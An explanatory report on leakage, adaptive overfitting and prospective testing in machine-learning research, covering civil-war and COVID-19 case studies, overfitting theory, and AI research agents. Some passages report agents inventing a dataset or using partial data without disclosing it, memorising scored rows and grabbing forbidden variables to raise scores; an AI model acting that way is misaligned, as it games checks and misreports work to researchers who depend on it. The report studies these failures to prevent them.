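# What past errors in machine-learning research imply for trusting discoveries made with AI

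## What leakage, overfitting and prospective tests are, and how AI systems now do research

Machine learning is a way of making a computer program from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Scientists in many fields use it, for example to recognise disease in a scan or to forecast where a civil war will start. They usually support their results by reporting how often the program gave the right answer on data they had set aside for testing. That number has often been too high. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted 294 papers in 17 fields that were affected by one family of errors alone, known as leakage. Meanwhile, software built on language models (programs trained on large amounts of text, which can write prose and code) has begun to do research itself. How much to trust its findings depends partly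 on whether it repeats the same mistakes.

### Training, tuning and testing a model

Suppose a hospital wants to detect diabetes from its ordinary records. It has 20,000 records, one for each of four visits by 5,000 patients. Each record contains measurements such as age, weight and blood pressure, plus a label showing whether a specialist confirmed diabetes or ruled it out. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual procedure. Developers turn each record's measurements into a list of numbers, called features, and feed the lists to a classifier. They then train the classifier by adjusting its internal parameters until its output matches the labels.

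Tuning chooses the settings that training does not change, such as how complex the classifier may become. Developers try several settings and compare the results on data not used in training, because a flexible enough classifier can reproduce all its training labels and still fail on anyone new. They therefore keep one portion of the data, the validation set, for tuning and another, the test set, for the final evaluation. When records are scarce, they often use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, score on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used once for scoring. Developers who choose a classifier by its score and then report that same score will probably overstate its performance. Wilimitis and Walsh (2023), in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, recommend nested cross-validation,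 with all choices made in an inner loop and the reported score computed in an outer one.

The test comes last. The hospital already knows which of the test patients have diabetes, so the score is useful only as an estimate of how well the classifier will do on future patients. If a finished classifier is right about a proportion $p$ of all future patients, and the hospital tests it once on each of $n$ patients drawn at random from the same population, the score will vary around $p$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p = 0.8$ and $n = 1{,}000$ that is about 1.3 percentage points, so the score will fall between roughly 77.5% and 82.5% nineteen times in twenty.

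That margin is valid only if the developers fixed the classifier before they scored it and the test patients are related to the training data in the same way future patients will be. Each error below comes from developers breaking one of those conditions, usually without noticing.

### Data leakage

Data leakage happens when a model receives information during training or selection that would be absent in real use, so that its test score is too high. Our imaginary hospital can produce it with one line of code. The developers want 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, so they shuffle the 20,000 visit records and split them, although each patient has four visits. For any given test visit, the chance that the same patient's other three visits are all in the test set too is about 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. In the other 99% of cases, the classifier has already trained on the same patient,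 with the same unusual combination of height, postcode and past operations, and the same diagnosis. It can score well by recognizing the patient instead of detecting the disease, which doesn't help it diagnose new patients.

Saeb and colleagues illustrate the problem with four people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second; two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If developers train on some of these people and test on the others, walking speed gives an accuracy of roughly 50%, no better than guessing. If each person instead contributes ten records and developers split the records at random, accuracy rises to 100%. Only one person walks at 0.4 metres per second, for example, so the model can learn from the training data that this person is healthy without learning anything about Parkinson's disease.

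Whether a split between training and test data leaks depends on the claim. Saeb and colleagues hold that a model meant to diagnose new people must be tested on new people, while a model meant to forecast one patient's future may train on that patient's past. Wilimitis and Walsh come close to reversing this advice, suggesting that splitting by record might suit diagnosis at a particular visit and that splitting by person suits prognosis. The disagreement shrinks when the split is matched to the people the model will be used on. Kapoor and Narayanan treat dependence between training and test data as leakage unless the scientific claim concerns a population with the same dependence. A hospital whose future visitors are mostly returning patients could therefore defend having some people in both sets, provided it trained on the earlier visits and tested on the later ones. That defense would fail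 if the hospital hoped to sell its classifier to other hospitals, where the patients would be new to the model.

Repeat visits are one of eight types of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish, and most of the others could strike the same hospital:

- The developers fill gaps in the blood-pressure column with an average taken over all the records, test records included, or they use all the records to decide which features to keep.
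- The features include prescriptions for metformin, a drug that doctors mostly give to people they have already diagnosed with diabetes. (The real case in Kapoor and Narayanan is a study that used blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure.)
- The test set contains visits from before the training visits, so the classifier draws on what was then the future.
- The developers drop the borderline patients, who are the hardest to diagnose, and then make claims about everybody.

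The last of these fits the definition only loosely, because no forbidden information has reached the classifier, but the score is still too high.

### Adaptive overfitting

Suppose the hospital now splits the data by patient. The developers score their classifier on the 1,000 test patients and get 78%. They change a setting and score it again, and after sixty rounds they report the best result, 84%. No test record entered the training data, but 84% is still too high an estimate for new patients, because the developers picked the version that best suited these particular 1,000 people, including their chance peculiarities. Inflating a score by repeatedly consulting the same test data while making choices is called adaptive overfitting.

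The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) quotes a 1973 warning by Duda and Hart that "training on the testing data" often goes unnoticed until someone obtains new samples. This can happen without deliberate tuning. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* points out that even if an algorithm has never used certain patients' data, its developer has, and that anyone who tries something on the test set is using the information in it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows that cross-validation does not prevent this, using the example of an analyst who checks which variables correlate with the outcome in the reserved data, then validates a classifier built from those variables on the same data. Before that paper proposed a way to reuse reserved data, the only known safe method was to collect new data each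 time an analysis depended on an earlier result.

The two errors overlap. Using the test data to choose features is leakage by Kapoor and Narayanan's definition, and it is also the first step of that analyst's overfitting. But leakage can spoil even the first score, while adaptive overfitting builds up over many scores. An auditor can often find leakage in the code, but after adaptive overfitting the final code may look clean because it no longer contains the fifty-nine discarded versions.

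### Retrospective and blind prospective tests

All the tests described so far are retrospective, meaning they use data that already existed when the developers built the method. They include the test on the carefully separated 20% and most of what medical researchers call external validation, in which they test a model on records from another hospital, if those records were already archived. Researchers can run a retrospective test honestly, but because the answers already existed, outsiders have to trust that none of them leaked into the method's development.

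Kapoor and Narayanan note that organisers of prediction competitions deal with this by having impartial third parties keep the evaluation data from every contestant until the end. Data that a separate party holds back in this way, and uses only to score a finished method, are called sequestered test data. In most scientific uses of machine learning, however, the researcher has the entire dataset while building the model.

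A blind prospective test goes further, because the developers fix their predictions before the answers exist or are released, and someone else scores them. Our hospital would freeze its classifier on 1 January, run it on every new patient for a year, and send each prediction to an outside party. Specialists who had not seen the predictions would then make the diagnoses, and the outside party would compare the two. These diagnoses could not leak into training or guide tuning, because they would not exist until after the classifier was frozen.

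A prospective test means waiting a year for results, and it doesn't remove every problem. A test at one hospital doesn't show whether the predictions would be as accurate elsewhere. If the specialists see the predictions, their diagnoses may shift towards them. And if a company ran ten prospective tests and published only the best, it would again be choosing a result by its score.

### Three kinds of AI research system

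The diabetes classifier performs one task. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) classes such tools as specialised scientific AI, along with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its other categories are assistants that respond to a researcher's requests, agents that work through longer tasks by themselves, and systems that also control laboratory robots. Jedlička warns that the categories overlap. Trust depends on how much of a study the software carries out before a person looks at the work, and three kinds of system stand out on that measure. All are built from AI agents, which are language models that plan, run code and use tools over many steps with little supervision.

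The simplest AI research system is a coding agent that analyses a dataset. A researcher supplies data and a question, and the agent does the work of a statistician. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) used two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, and each run of one experiment produced a plan, an analysis script, a written conclusion and a table of estimates. An agent given the diabetes records would have to decide for itself how to split them into training and test sets. The standard one-line command shuffles rows, and each row in that table is a visit, so visits by the same patient could end up in both sets.

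A co-scientist proposes hypotheses for people to test. Google's Co-Scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, starts from a research goal in ordinary language. One agent generates hypotheses from the literature, another criticises them, and a third ranks them in a tournament of simulated debates, using chess-style ratings. Other agents rework the leading candidates, and the cycle repeats. The scientist can add ideas or constraints at any point. The ratings come from a language model's comparisons, so even the top-ranked hypothesis has not yet been tested by experiment. The experiments take place in a laboratory, under human control. When the journal *Nature* published Co-Scientist in May 2026 alongside Robin, a similar system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, both teams stressed, according to Nature Asia,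 that a scientist would always be in the loop.

The third kind is the AI scientist system, which carries out several stages of research, from hypothesis to paper. The best-documented example is The AI Scientist.

### The AI Scientist and its workshop paper

The Tokyo company Sakana AI built The AI Scientist with academic partners in Canada and Britain. The system does machine-learning research, where the experiments run entirely on computers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes four phases. After a user names a topic, the system proposes ideas, each with a plan for experiments, and discards any that too closely resemble published work. It then runs the experiments, writes the paper in the format of a conference submission, and passes it to an automated reviewer, which is also a language model.

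The experimental phase is a search guided by results. In the more autonomous version, a language model writes a plan and a script, and the system runs the script. If the script crashes, the system marks the attempt as faulty and may try to repair it. If it works, a second model inspects the plots. The system repeats this along many branches in parallel, favouring those that another language model rates as promising, based partly on their performance figures. The work passes through four stages: a first working version, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations (experiments that remove or alter one component at a time to see what it contributes). At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best attempt as the starting point for the next. The system therefore uses scores repeatedly by design, which does no harm if they come from validation data and a separate test set is kept for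 the end. If they come from the test data, the search will overfit to them much as the sixty-round developers did, but faster.

In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the average acceptance threshold. The other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as arranged beforehand. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three papers would have met the main conference's standard.

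The one-in-three result depended on human selection, so it is not the system's success rate. According to *The AI Scientist-v2*, the earlier technical report (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), the system generated about forty ideas, from which the team chose three. The system then ran the whole process several times for each idea, and the team submitted the best manuscript from each set. Nobody edited the text, code or results. The team's stated aim was to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that would pass review, and they left the question of how often for later.

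The successful paper reported a negative result. The system had used made-up arithmetic expressions to test whether penalizing abrupt changes in a network's internal representations would help it handle new combinations of familiar parts, and had found no significant improvement. When the team examined the code, it found that the training and test sets overlapped by approximately 57%. This is the same mistake the hospital made, with arithmetic expressions instead of patients. It is also close to what this subject calls a silent error, a mistake that raises no warning and that a reader cannot see in the final report. Neither of the two reviews the team was able to publish mentions the overlap, and both ask for broader experiments. The overlap may also have hidden any benefit from the penalty. The test measured recall on expressions the network had already seen in training, and a technique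 that helps only with new combinations would show little benefit there.

The models inside The AI Scientist date from 2025 at the latest, and developers have since announced successors. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) describes a system that takes a problem from a human expert and runs the rest of the study without intervention. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) presents a system that runs on coding agents and can work either as a co-scientist or on its own, which shows that the three kinds are merging quickly. The number of studies is also rising. According to the Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in twelve weeks.

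AI research systems may well repeat the errors of earlier machine-learning research, because they learned to write analysis code from code that people wrote and often run it on the same public datasets. Critics in Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* worry that these systems will flood the literature with untrustworthy work. But the comparison with earlier research could also make AI findings seem less reliable than they are. An agent can store every script it ran, including those it discarded, which few human teams have done, and a hypothesis that survives a laboratory experiment does not depend on a test set.

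## Errors found when published machine-learning research was re-examined

Nobody knows what share of published machine-learning research is wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers by adding up those flagged in 22 reviews, in which researchers had examined their own fields. All 22 reviews reported leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan did not check a sample of papers, so their count cannot be used to estimate that share. They present it as a lower bound because fields use different names for the same mistakes, which made a systematic search difficult.

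Princeton University's project page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, lists 41 reviews covering 30 fields and 648 affected papers, in a table last updated in May 2024. Twenty of the entries give the number of papers reviewed as well as the number affected, and together they come to 560 affected papers out of 1,014, or 55%. This is not a reliable overall error rate, because the table includes only reviews that found errors and so leaves out papers from any review that found none. The rates also vary widely, from 18 of 122 papers in one neuroimaging review to 17 of 17 in satellite imaging, and a single review of legal research supplies 156 of the 648 affected papers. The other 21 entries don't give the number of papers reviewed, and seven of them concern one criticised paper each.

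There is also a bias toward undercounting, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* says its total of about 650 is probably a vast underestimate. It also notes that most of the affected fields are medical, and suggests that this is probably because medicine checks its past work more carefully. If so, the growth in the total from 294 to 648 reflects an increase in checking more than an increase in errors.

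Some reviews start from a defined set of papers, so they can report how common an error is within that set. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security research that uses language models, found data leakage in 57% of the papers it considered. That figure counts every paper with leakage, whether or not the leakage made its conclusions false. Finding out how much a leak matters requires removing it and running the analysis again.

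### Civil-war prediction, before and after correction

Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, which gives each factor (national income, say) a single weight, adds up the weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. From 2016, several teams reported that more complex methods did much better. One was the random forest, which combines many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the data. Most of the teams measured success by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case of war than to a randomly chosen case of peace. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

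Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers published between January 2016 and May 2021 and found 124, of which 15 predicted civil war and tested the predictions on separate data. Twelve of the 15 teams had shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of these 12 papers, the only ones of the 12 that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. All four had appeared in top-ten journals in political science and international relations.

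Muchlinski and colleagues made an instructive error in a 2016 paper, where they tested a random forest on 896 rows of data, 19 of them recording the start of a war. More than 95% of the values in this test set were missing, which the paper did not mention, and 70 of the 90 variables were blank in every row. The team filled the gaps with software that estimates missing values from the rest of the table, but they ran it on the training and test data together and let it use the column recording war or peace.

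The appendix to the 2022 preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* traces one variable, agricultural exports as a share of the economy. In the original data, the values for war and peace overlapped heavily. In the filled-in training data they separated completely, and the test rows marked as peace received values close to the peace values in the training data. The random forest could therefore predict war or peace from a number that the software had derived from the war and peace labels. It gained more from the leak than logistic regression did, because a tree can learn that peace goes with one narrow band of values, whereas a single weight can only make war steadily more or less likely as the value rises. The leak inflated both scores and made the more complex method look like the better one.

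Kapoor and Narayanan isolated the effect in a small simulation in the preprint. They generated 2,000 artificial cases with one informative variable, deleted between 0% and 95% of its values, and filled the gaps in the same faulty way. Measured accuracy rose as they deleted more, although deleting data should make prediction harder.

Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) inherited this mistake by reusing the training dataset that Muchlinski and colleagues had released. They split it into training and test portions after its missing values had been filled in, so information had already leaked between the two. Kaufman and colleagues (2019) made a different mistake. Some of their predictors recorded the outcome under another name, such as another research group's count of civil wars in progress.

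| Paper | Best complex model, reported | Corrected | Best logistic regression, reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues (accuracy, not AUC) | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

After correction, the complex models' lead disappears or shrinks to almost nothing. In the work by Kaufman and colleagues, a rule that predicts whatever happened last year scores 0.975, as good as any of the models. The logistic regressions were also at a disadvantage because political scientists had built them to explain past wars rather than predict new ones. The corrected figures are not definitive either. Kapoor and Narayanan warn in their preprint that a test set with 95% of its values missing is a poor test even when someone fills the gaps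 properly.

Besides the leakage, nine of the twelve papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. Blair and Sambanis (2020), whose paper had no leak, reported an AUC of 0.85 from a test set containing 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 and found no significant advantage over the rival models.

### COVID-19 imaging models

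In 2020 hundreds of teams tried to diagnose COVID-19, or predict its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed the results in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*. According to the preprint of their review, they found 2,212 papers and preprints, judged 415 relevant from the title or abstract, kept 319 after reading the full text, and kept the 61 that documented their methods well enough to assess. They concluded that none of the models had potential clinical use. They found a high risk of bias in at least one respect in 54 of the 61 papers, and could not rule it out in the other seven.

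The causes were often simple. Anyone could contribute images to some of the public collections, so researchers using them could not know whether the patients really had COVID-19. Some teams used children as the healthy comparison group, and a classifier can then do well by telling children from adults. One team claimed to have tested its model on an outside dataset without realising that the dataset included the two collections used to train the model. Only 13 of the 61 teams had published the code needed to reproduce their results.

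The number of flawed papers in the review also depends on which flaws one counts. The Princeton University table lists 16 of the 62 papers as having leakage or related pitfalls, but Roberts and colleagues would not have used any of the models they reviewed.

### How the errors came to light

Roberts and colleagues found badly chosen patients and missing information mainly by reading the papers. Among the deep-learning papers that failed the documentation check, 61% did not adequately explain how the team had picked its final model, which a reader would need to know to assess adaptive overfitting.

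According to the Princeton University page, nobody could have found any of the four civil-war errors by reading the text. Even having the code was not always enough. Two groups published critiques of the Muchlinski paper, and Muchlinski and colleagues replied with revised code. Neither critique mentioned the faulty gap-filling, which was in both the original and the revised code. One of the critics was Wang, whose own analysis used the leaked dataset.

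Kapoor and Narayanan found the error by rerunning the analysis, but they could not explain where 777 labels in the released training data came from. The original source had no record of whether a war began in those rows, yet the filled-in version labeled them "peace". The labels remain unexplained in the preprint because Muchlinski and colleagues had not shared the code they used to fill in the data.

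Few published papers are re-examined. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* points out that peer reviewers aren't expected to check code. It also cites a study of 1,800 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, in which 93% of the authors did not share it. According to *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, data leakage in a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* was discovered only after the paper had been cited more than 600 times.

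### Does the record apply to AI agents?

The reuse of damaged data is the part of this record that applies most directly to discoveries made with AI. Wang's problem did not depend on who did the analysis. An AI agent working on public data, as many do, could download the same file, split it correctly and get the same inflated score, and its code would look correct.

The pressure to get a good score also affects automated research, even without anything like human ambition. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) set the task of predicting, at admission, whether a patient would die in hospital. The available data included facts that nobody knows at admission, such as the length of the stay. A simple procedure with no language model, which adds whichever variable most improves the score on validation data, picked these forbidden variables, and language-model agents often did too. Any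 system that searches for a high score will tend to use leaked information if there is any. The human preference for positive results still has an effect, because people decide which of an agent's results to publish.

Errors can be at least as hard to spot in papers written by AI agents as in papers written by people. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes two examples from tests of the AI scientist system Agent Laboratory. One run used only part of the supplied data, another invented a dataset, and neither resulting paper disclosed this. In runs of The AI Scientist-v2, the same experiments found none of the leaks they were designed to detect, though that system also tended to change the data.

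The strongest objection to the comparison is that agents take instructions. In the September 2026 runs by Bao and colleagues, agents built on GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash never used forbidden variables when told to use only what is known at admission, but always did without that instruction. In a run with Claude Fable 5.1, the agent avoided them without being told. No one in 2016 could have expected a one-sentence instruction to make every political scientist avoid such errors. However, the study is a small preprint, and clinical experts have not yet validated its rules. Agents on older models, tested a month earlier, had often broken the same instruction.

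The person writing the instruction also has to know what to forbid. Newer models do appear to know the textbook rules. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), several of them agreed that a published gesture-recognition study had a flawed test, although this was a single study that people had already criticised. But a model that knows a rule when asked about it may still break it while trying to raise a score. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes a coding agent whose scripts used test data to prepare the training data, an error similar to Muchlinski's. This happened often enough that the developers added a second agent to check each script before it ran. Textbook rules would not have helped with the variables that misled Kaufman and colleagues. Spotting those required knowing what each column measured and when it was recorded.

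Agents can also be rerun, and they can keep logs that would have settled the question of the 777 rows in minutes. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes using audit agents, which work from a study's recorded steps, to prevent a test-set leak and to detect downloads that the rules did not allow. The auditors need some independence, however. *CrossAudit* (2026) argues that agents trained on similar data may share blind spots, so a reviewing agent may miss the errors that the agent it reviews tends to make. The paper offers no measurement of this, but human researchers had a similar problem in the civil-war literature, where a critic and the team he criticised relied on the same bad file.

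This record can't be used to estimate how often AI agents make errors, because it has no error rate even for people. Some of the causes that Kapoor and Narayanan propose, such as researchers' lack of training in machine learning, may also fit agents poorly. Agents' errors may be distributed differently too. Human teams in 30 fields mostly rediscovered the same mistakes separately, whereas thousands of runs of one model could all make the same mistake in the same week, and one correction to the model or its instructions could remove it from all of them. AI-assisted findings can also fail in ways other than leakage. For example, the dispute over 41 materials that a robot laboratory reported making in 2023 was about identifying what was in the sample, and a clean test set would not have resolved it.

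Logging makes it possible to find an error, but only if someone looks. Anyone who opened the Muchlinski test file could have seen that most of it was blank, but two sets of critics with a professional interest in the paper published objections without mentioning the missing data.

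## What statistical theory says about running many analyses

An AI agent can split its data properly, write correct code and still report a false result, because anyone who runs enough analyses will eventually get a good score by luck. Statisticians can calculate the size of this effect, which depends on how many analyses the agent runs, how much test data it has, and whether it uses earlier results to choose what to try next.

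### Picking the best of many worthless methods

Suppose that half of a group of patients have a disease and that nothing in their records predicts it. Any classifier will then be correct for half of future patients, on average. If a team tests one classifier on 400 patients, its measured accuracy will vary around 50% with a standard error of $\sigma = \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/400}$, or 2.5 percentage points. If the team tests $K$ classifiers and reports only the best, the reported accuracy will probably be above 50%, and a short argument gives a limit on how far above.

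Let $X_1, \dots, X_K$ be the amounts by which luck raises or lowers the $K$ scores. Each follows roughly a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. For any positive number $t$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max X_i]} \le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t \max X_i}\right] \le \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{tX_i}\right] = K e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so the exponential of an average cannot exceed the average of the exponentials. The next inequality holds because the largest of $K$ positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. The final step uses the standard formula for a normal variable. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\max X_i] \le \ln K / t + t\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2 \ln K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln K}$.

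This limit applies even if the classifiers resemble one another. If they are independent, the expected best score comes out slightly below it:

| Worthless classifiers tested | Limit, 400 patients | Expected best, 400 patients | Expected best, 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.4% | 53.8% | 50.8% |
| 1,000 | 59.3% | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| 10,000 | 60.7% | 59.6% | 51.9% |

Increasing the number of attempts from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 1.5 points to the gap, and using four times as many patients halves it. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) gives the general rule that when an analyst fixes $k$ questions in advance and answers them from $n$ records, the error grows only as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$.

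If all sixty versions of the imaginary hospital's classifier had been equally good, luck alone would have raised the best score from 78% to about 81%. The other three points of the reported 84% would have to come from real improvement or from the developers using earlier scores to guide later versions.

A larger test set does not reduce the bias from leakage. Suppose 57% of the test cases also appear in the training data, roughly the overlap in The AI Scientist's workshop paper. A binary classifier that memorises its training cases and guesses at the rest will score about 78.5%, whether the test set has 400 cases or 400,000. Collecting more data can even introduce a leak. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes a filter on outside data, added because an agent that fetches its own data may unintentionally import near-copies of the test molecules.

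In practice some methods really are better than others, so a high score partly reflects real accuracy. Suppose the true accuracies of 1,000 classifiers vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the chance error in each score has the same standard deviation. The best score will be about 61.5%, and that classifier's true accuracy will be about 55.7%. The team has found something useful but reports double its real gain over 50%.

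### When each analysis depends on earlier answers

The limit above assumes that the team fixed its $K$ classifiers before seeing any scores. A team that reacts to its scores can do much worse. Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess at random on the same 400 patients, whose disease nobody can predict. The team scores each classifier, reverses the answers of any that scored below 50%, and combines all 1,000 by majority vote.

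After the reversals, each classifier is right about 52% of the time on these patients. A majority vote of all 1,000 combines these slight advantages and will score about 90% on the same patients, whereas picking the best single classifier would have given 58%. On new patients, the vote will be right half the time. The team used the earlier scores only once, to decide which classifiers to reverse.

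Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, studied how many population averages, such as a classifier's accuracy, an analyst can estimate to within a tolerance $\tau$ from a dataset of $n$ records. If the analyst chooses all $m$ averages in advance, a dataset whose size grows as $\log m/\tau^2$ is enough, so the number of averages rises exponentially with $n$. If the analyst chooses them in response to earlier estimates, and each estimate is the exact average in the data, the number is only about proportional to $n$.

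Their remedy was to add a small random error to every answer. The idea comes from differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data in which changing any one person's record hardly alters the probability of any answer. An analyst who gets only such answers learns very little about individual records, so can't build a method around their peculiarities. In the voting example, a test server that added random errors of about 5 points to each score would cut the final result from 90% to about 71%. Dwork and colleagues proved that a fast algorithm of this kind can answer about $n^2$ questions, and that a very slow one can answer nearly exponentially many. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no fast algorithm can validly answer more than about $n^3$. *Algorithmic Stability for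 Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) extended the guarantees to more kinds of question.

These results describe how the number of questions grows with the number of records, but they omit constants that can be large. The $n^2$ result requires $n$ to be at least some constant times $\sqrt{m}(\log m)^{3/2}/\tau^{5/2}$. If that constant were 1, a million records would support fewer than 1,000 questions at a tolerance of 5 points. For 400 patients, the result guarantees nothing.

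Dwork and colleagues also gave an algorithm whose data requirement grows in proportion to the number of rounds in which the analyst reacts to answers, but only with the logarithm of the number of questions. An AI system that launches 1,000 analyses at once and then looks at the results has used one round, whereas an agent that changes its script after every score uses a round each time.

### How much overfitting researchers have measured

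The voting example describes the worst an analyst could do. Researchers who have checked real competitions have mostly found much less overfitting.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. For ImageNet, they returned to Flickr for images uploaded in a similar period, hired workers through the same service with the same instructions, and assembled 10,000 new test images. The classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet set and 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 set.

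Repeated tuning does not seem to explain the drop in accuracy. Later models had gone through more tuning, so they should have lost the most, but the models with the highest original scores tended to lose the least. The ranking hardly changed. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, and each extra point on CIFAR-10 corresponded to 1.7. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images. So the competitions had picked out better methods, but their scores did not reliably predict accuracy on new images, even images the team had collected by nearly the same procedure.

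The evidence from Kaggle's prediction competitions is mixed. Entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard during a competition, but Kaggle bases the final ranking on data they have never been scored on. In 2014, Dwork and colleagues cited these competitions as clear evidence that reusing a test set causes overfitting. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings in over a hundred competitions and, according to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Both can be true if serious overfitting happens only occasionally. The 2025 study also examined automated searches for a model's best settings and found no harm from over-searching in about 60% of them.

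One explanation is that an analyst who checks only whether a new method clearly beats the previous best learns very little from each test, as Blum and Hardt (2015) observed in *The Ladder*. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) calculated how little in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Suppose an agent makes 50 submissions, is told only "better" or "not better" each time, and improves at most seven times. It could have received about 14 million different sequences of answers by its seventh improvement, so it could have arrived at no more than 14 million different models. The error bound depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only about 16. With 5,000 test cases, the score of the seventh improvement is therefore guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to be within 4.7 points of its true value.

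Bertran and colleagues then tested agents built on Claude Opus on eight datasets. Agents told only "better" or "not better" did as well as agents that saw exact scores. In a separate experiment, another agent had to recreate each successful model from a description of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), without access to the validation data. It came within 5% of the original, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. This suggests that the agents' gains came from ordinary good choices that anyone in the field could describe briefly.

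The reassurance depends on how the agent behaves and what it can see. When Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score whatever it took, the validation result at 38 of 102 checkpoints was over 10% better than the result on unseen data. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), a study of software for segmenting Quran recitations, found that one agent memorised the rows on which it was being scored without any such instruction, while another kept its method general even when that lowered its score. Each agent behaved the same way in all its runs.

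### What coding agents lose by trusting their own scores

MLE-bench, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, tests AI agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions and awards a medal when a submission would have earned one against the human entrants. It bases medals on Kaggle's final rankings because submissions sometimes overfit the public leaderboard.

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran agents on 22 of these competitions for 24 hours each. Each agent wrote many candidate solutions, scored them by cross-validation and submitted the highest-scoring one. With one standard agent, the validation score kept rising through the day while performance on the hidden test data levelled off and even declined slightly. Picking the final solution by its test score instead raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

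That figure probably overstates the loss. Choosing the best of many solutions by test score favors those that scored well by luck, so the result has the same bias as the 58% in the table above. A selection rule that doesn't use the test scores could not recover all 13 points.

A largely overlapping team at Meta then looked for the cause in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). They reproduced the decline when agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores. Each solution had its own split, so some scored high because their split was easy. Others got a perfect score from a bug, and the search kept building on the buggy solution. The team changed the procedure so that a separate program scored every solution on the same hidden 10% of the data, and used another hidden 10% to choose the final submission. With this change, the decline disappeared, and the agents'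 average position on the human leaderboards improved by 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72 hours. Their results were still about 4 points below what choosing by test score would have given.

Selecting on the 10% that had guided the search gave almost the same result as selecting on the untouched 10%, so Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the problem to noisy evaluation rather than memorised data. The distinction helps in fixing the problem, although picking the best of many noisy scores still produces the best-of-$K$ effect. They also warn that real overfitting may appear when agents have more computing power.

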